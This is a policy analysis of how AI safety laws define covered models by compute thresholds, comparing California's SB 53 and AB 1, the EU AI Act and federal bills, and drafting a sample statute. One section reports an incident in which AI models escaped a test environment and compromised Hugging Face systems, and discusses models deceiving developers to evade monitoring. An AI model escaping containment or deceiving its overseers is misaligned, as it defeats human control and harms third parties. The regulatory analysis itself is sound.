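A law aimed at a fixed danger could lower its threshold on a schedule, for example by halving it every January. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 after five years. If efficiency doubled every 17 months, the right threshold would be about 9 × 10^24, so the law would cover too many models. If it doubled every 4.6 months, the right threshold would be about 10^22, and the scheduled one would be hundreds of times too high. The schedule therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates differ widely.

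Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a definition. But if the whole law expires, its opponents can end it by blocking a vote to renew it. It would be safer to let only the numerical threshold expire and have a stricter one replace it, so that the companies covered by the law also want a review. A review date with no consequence, like the one in SB 53, puts much less pressure on anyone.

A statute can also combine a broad definition with a detailed annex, much as Executive Order 14110 did. If the details go out of date, a court can still apply the general words. But companies can't be sure what those words cover, and someone still needs the power to amend the annex.

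A rebuttable presumption like the EU's corrects errors for individual models without changing the text. A US statute could add a presumption in the other direction, for example by treating models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as exempt unless the government proves in court that they have a listed dangerous ability. The government could then regulate an efficient model without a new rule, but it would have to gather the evidence and win each case.

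### A sample definition

The following definition, for an imagined federal statute, combines several of these tools. Its fallback differs from the one in SB 1047, which would have kept the old numbers if the agency did nothing.

A statute can define which AI models it covers by a number and let an agency change that number by rule. For example, it could cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting all later training and the operations that other models used to write the training data. The threshold would be 10^24 for a model whose developer knew or should have known that it learned from a covered model's outputs. The agency could add a model at or below its threshold by finding that it scores at least as high as a reference model on the agency's test, and remove a model above its threshold by finding that it scores lower. The agency would have to choose the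 reference model from those on the market on January 1, 2026, and keep a working copy. By July 1 each year, it would have to reset both thresholds and update the test by rule, so that the definition keeps covering models as capable as the reference model. It could also replace training compute with another measure, including a test of capability. If no new rule had taken effect by that date, both thresholds would fall by half, but not below 10^23.

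Paragraph (a) sets the compute filter at a tenth of California's number because the filter mainly decides which models the agency looks at. Paragraph (b) is the capability alternative, which can add or remove a model. The reference model stays the same every year because the definition is meant to capture a fixed level of ability. Paragraph (c) uses the tenfold reduction that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for reused models. Paragraph (d) sets the review date, gives the agency a purpose to follow and expressly lets it stop using compute, which should help against a major questions challenge. Paragraph (e) is the fallback.

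Suppose the reference model would score 70 on the benchmark used for the six invented systems. The definition covers A, the biggest model, and B, the strongest. It covers C, the distilled student, and D's model only until the agency confirms that they score too low. If the agency issues no rule for three years, the main number falls to 1.25 × 10^24, and the definition still covers the cheaper copies of both A and B, which SB 53 would miss. It never covers F, the protein model, because F isn't general-purpose, so specialized biological models would need a separate definition.

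### How each part can fail

The compute filter in (a) is written for a product with one model and one training total. Fenwick & West describe a method called mixture of agents, in which several models use one another's answers to produce a final one. Researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. Each model could be below 10^25 even though the combination was much better than any of them. A drafter could add up the six totals, but the filter would then also cover people who combine small free models for ordinary purposes.

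The filter will also cover many harmless models, probably more than a hundred by the end of 2028, and each must be tested before it can be exempted. If the agency is short of staff, small developers could wait months for a test while still subject to the full duties.

The capability alternative in (b) works only for models that the agency knows about and has time to test. A developer that reaches the reference score with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to report itself, and the agency may not hear of the model until it is on sale. Making every developer run the test would solve this but burden thousands of start-ups. The test can also miss abilities that appear only when a model runs in a particular agent scaffold. Finally, the agency needs a working copy of the reference model, which a company may refuse to hand over unless the statute compels it.

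The distillation rule in (c) depends on what a developer knew. A company that secretly trained on a rival's answers will deny it, while one that used ordinary web pages may have to prove that it didn't know how much of the text came from chatbots. The tenfold reduction may also be too large, given the 2.5-fold saving in the MiniLLM experiment. The rule would then cover some student models that are much weaker than models trained directly with 10^25 FLOP, and the agency would have to test those too.

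Under (d), the agency might set the number far too high because its leadership opposes the law. The stated purpose gives a court some basis for overturning that rule, but the lawsuit could take years. An agency that takes 18 months to finish a rule would miss every other deadline unless it started the next rule before finishing the last one. Congress would probably have to shorten the comment procedure to make yearly updates realistic.

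The fallback in (e) protects against an agency that does nothing, but not against one that makes a bad decision. An agency that wanted a lower number could get it by missing the deadline, without having to defend its choice. Annual halving may be too fast or too slow. After seven missed deadlines, the main number would reach its floor of 10^23, a level that hundreds of models had already passed by 2025. A developer could start training a model just under the threshold in June and find in July that the law covers it. Applying the number in force when training starts would prevent this, but developers would then have a reason to begin their largest runs in June.

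## How did lawmakers change their definitions in 2026, and what do they disagree about?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By December, a California legislator had introduced a bill to widen the law's definitions and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The EU has used that threshold since 2025, and critics there think it covers too many models.

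### Which definition let the incident through?

SB 53 requires a report only if an event passes two tests. The model has to be a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the event has to be a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
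- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far less than what the law counts as a catastrophe, which rules out the first three kinds. Only the fourth, which doesn't require an injury, could have applied. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got around the controls meant to isolate them while running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking ability. A lawyer could argue over whether that was deception and whether a hacking test is designed to bring out that behaviour.

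The compute threshold is harder to judge because OpenAI keeps its training totals secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed the 10^26 figure for leaving the incident outside regulation. But *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. The complaint treats OpenAI as covered by SB 53, but one model above 10^26 is enough to cover the company, so the complaint doesn't show how much compute went into the models that reached Hugging Face.

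The next table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the legislature had changed one definition, the other, or both.

| Change to SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only if it counts as deception | No |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | Only if it counts as deception | Only if it counts as deception |
| Cover loss of control without injury | Yes | No |
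| Both | Yes | Yes |

The definition of an incident therefore probably excluded the event, whatever the models' compute. The compute threshold may also have excluded it. McCandlish's explanation looks incomplete, since lowering the threshold alone would have left the same argument about deception. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is less definite than the state officials were. It says that it is "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold, and that most public knowledge of these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

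SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, so an incident definition that requires an injury is awkward because it delays the information until after the harm. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the statute, describe timely reports as essential for telling public authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law gathers information first because governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early and may leave people exposed if they wait.

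Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law, Pho reports. He is right about the definition of an incident, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. But if OpenAI's models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

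The incident was, however, reportable under the EU's AI Act, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason for the difference is probably that the EU's code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events a developer should report. The EU's lower compute threshold also makes it much more likely that the models were covered.

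California could still investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But an investigation like this starts after the public knows something happened, and companies with a reporting duty are supposed to tell the government sooner.

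### What California's review recommended

In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. These dangers don't depend on whether the model involved is the best on the market.

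The state's Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

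Taken literally, "all AI companies" is far wider than any definition in SB 53 and would include the small company with the hiring classifier in the earlier example, for which a shutdown plan would make little sense. The testing recommendation would extend the law to more companies and to an earlier stage of development. SB 53 lets a developer wait until it releases a model to publish a transparency report, whereas testing during training would apply months earlier.

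The recommendation on self-improvement needs a new kind of definition because it concerns an activity, which no compute figure for one model can describe. The governor's summary describes a model that designs its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a laboratory could keep one engineer to approve each step and argue that the rule didn't apply. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. A better test would measure how much of the research AI does, though there is no agreed way to measure that.

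Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### AB 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7. It keeps SB 53's structure but changes who and what the law covers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, says it covers more companies and more of the development process. The compute figure in this table comes from Mowshowitz's reading of the bill in *RTFB* (2026), and the rest of the AB 1 column comes from Bauer-Kahan's office.

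| | SB 53 | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Extended to cover the incidents of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
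| Assessment for catastrophic risk | Large developers follow their own published framework | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |

AB 1 therefore closes both gaps that may have kept the Hugging Face incident from being covered. That is sensible, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell which gap applied.

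A threshold of 10^25 is about right for now. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, about 37 months before AB 1. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled about every 11 months since then, which is plausible, a tenfold cut makes up for the progress.

If efficiency doubles every year, a threshold lowered tenfold will be as out of date in about three years and four months as 10^26 is now. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, that would take about 15 months. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so at the faster rate most of the benefit would be gone before the law applied. AB 1 needs an updating mechanism at least as much as SB 53 did.

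AB 1 would newly cover models in two of the six invented systems, assuming it leaves the rest of SB 53's model definition unchanged. These are B, the strongest model on the market, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model inside D, the office agent, which took 3 × 10^25. The distilled student, at 8 × 10^24, would still fall just below the threshold. Three years later, AB 1 would cover the lower-compute copy of A (5 × 10^25) but not the copy of B (7.5 × 10^24), even though B's copy is stronger.

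The new test for large developers can cover a company that has raised billions and sold nothing, which a revenue test would miss. It also separates the rule for who counts as a frontier developer from the rule for who must admit evaluators. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the chip price used earlier, so many start-ups could afford one. Under AB 1, a start-up that did such a run would be a frontier developer, but it would not have to admit evaluators unless it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

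Mistakes in a wider definition also do more harm when the duties are heavier. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the laws in California, New York and Illinois, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a good argument for starting with light duties. If a transparency law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer writes an unnecessary report. Under AB 1, wrongly covering a large company could put state-assigned evaluators in its offices, and wrongly excluding one could leave a dangerous model with no outside check.

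If AB 1 passes, California's definition will also differ from those of New York and Illinois, which copied its 10^26 FLOP threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would then be a frontier model in California but unregulated in New York until legislators there amended their law.

Two other California proposals go further. SB 27, also introduced on December 7, would limit the share of a company's compute that it can spend on AI research and would delay the use of new models in that research, according to Mowshowitz. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this limit rises with the company's total compute. Better algorithms still weaken it, because the same share supports more research every year. Mowshowitz writes that the government would decide how the limits change over time, which could correct for this. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, so it depends less on fine distinctions between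 models.

### Developers, hosts and users

AB 1 applies to companies that train the most advanced models, so it would still put no duties on the firm that sells D, the office agent. CSIS identifies which companies a law covers as one of the main ways AI laws differ. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also put them on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

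OpenAI's blueprint now asks governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI benefits from sharing responsibility, but the proposal is sound for agents, since whoever runs an agent decides which tools it has and keeps the records. The Hugging Face incident is a poor example of the need for it. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and designed the test, so a law that covered only developers could have covered everything that went wrong on OpenAI's side.

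### Anthropic and David Sacks

The same number is disputed in Washington. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

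Sacks developed the point on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, so developers of weaker systems would have to follow rules written for stronger ones. Safety compliance is largely a fixed cost, so a large laboratory can absorb it more easily than a start-up, and the rules would protect the companies that asked for them.

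Anthropic argues that a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer covers many of the most capable models. McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models came four days after Sacks's second statement. If the disclosure is right, only some leading models use around 10^27 operations, and a threshold near that level would exclude several of this year's frontier models. An efficient leading model may use less than ten times 10^25 operations.

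The disclosure doesn't resolve the complaint about start-ups, which depends on whether the law also has a size limit. Suppose a leading laboratory's largest model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and two start-ups have each trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP for about $28 million. One start-up spends $60 million a year on frontier research and the other spends $150 million. The last column uses AB 1's spending limit.

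| Developer | Covered above 10^27 | Covered above 10^26 | Covered above 10^25 | Above 10^25 and $100 million in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up spending $60 million | No | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up spending $150 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Without a size limit, Sacks's forecast is reasonable as a claim about what will happen eventually. Only tens of models had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. But if the price of computing falls 30% a year, a training run of that size will cost under $5 million in three years and a little over $2 million in five, which many companies could afford. A size limit would exclude most of those companies, and Anthropic wants the 10^25 figure to apply to large developers. Both sides could still be right if the draft's size limit were low enough that many start-ups would pass it through ordinary growth, as the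 second start-up in the table would.

Sacks's suspicion about motives is harder to test. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only the leading laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That reply works for AB 1, which puts evaluators only in large developers, but less well for Anthropic's own draft, which combines a wide definition with light duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls this draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

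Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, supports mandatory government testing before release for "frontier-defining models", because their abilities may be new and their risks less understood. Less advanced models would get less scrutiny, with outside checks increasing as risk grows. This would meet much of Sacks's objection, but someone would still have to decide which models define the frontier, the same difficulty as with the EU's "most advanced models".

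### The bills in Congress

Congress had four main proposals on frontier AI in 2026. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Power over covered models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
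| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Audits of leading laboratories twice a year | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models; the least prescriptive of the three later bills | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | The same, plus government approval before any release | Leaves stronger ones in force |
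| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger ones in force |

The sponsors disagree mainly over these powers, which determine how exact a definition needs to be. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs a licence to release a covered model. A definition that is too broad would delay harmless products until an official approved them, and one that is too narrow would allow the release of a dangerous model without federal approval. Errors in the definition matter less under twice-yearly audits, because a company covered by mistake can keep selling while the auditors work.

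The Great American AI Act draft seems to be aimed at very few companies. Tech Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind are the laboratories that would be audited under it. Sexton's list of frontier models, drawn up a month earlier, included seven companies. A definition that covers only the four laboratories would satisfy Sacks and be easy to enforce, but it would miss a dangerous model from any other developer.

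The draft's freeze on state laws, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports, would make that matter more. A gap in the federal definition can be harmless if California's definition covers the same model, but a suspended state law cannot fill the gap. Suppose Congress had set exactly the right threshold in June 2026, and efficiency doubled every year. By June 2029 the threshold would be eight times too high, and a bill like AB 1 could not have corrected it in the meantime. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The three later bills drop the freeze, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

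All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could keep a definition up to date if Congress expressly gave it that power. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, but no statute specifies which companies count as frontier developers.

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of a company's scale, including capital raised, research spending, revenue, staff numbers and training compute above 10^26. It adds a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. A commission could adjust the compute figure by regulation. A company would find it hard to stay small by all six measures at once, but its lawyers and accountants would have to track six numbers, most of which go out of date at different speeds.

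### Why 10^25 is too low in Brussels and necessary in Sacramento

According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments were urging the European Commission in April 2026 to update its threshold of 10^25, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Critics said the number reflected the technology of 2023. The threshold had not changed by early December. Bertuzzi describes the question as a test of how well an adaptable rule can coexist with legal predictability. For example, a developer that began a long training run in the spring would not want the threshold to change in the autumn.

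One published recommendation would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, California's current level, while AB 1 would lower California's to 10^25, the EU's current level. Both proposals can be reasonable because the threshold serves a different purpose in each law.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. California's 2026 proposals aim more at preventing a catastrophe, which calls for a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

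The laws also differ in what they require of developers whose models exceed the threshold. In the EU, a company whose model passes 10^25 takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties, even if the company is small. Under AB 1, a small company above 10^25 would have some duties, but the evaluators would go only to developers that spend heavily on research. A low threshold would therefore cause fewer problems in California than in the EU.

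The European Commission can designate models that fall below its threshold, but California has no such power and must rely on AB 1's lower threshold to cover them. A higher threshold is therefore safer in the EU than it would be in California, but only if the Commission uses this power.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens the European case for a 10^26 FLOP threshold for the same reason. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, including some of the advanced models that the Act is meant to cover. The Commission would have to find and designate those models one at a time. If both proposals had been law this year, a developer that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP could have had state-assigned evaluators in its San Francisco offices, but would not have had to notify the Commission.
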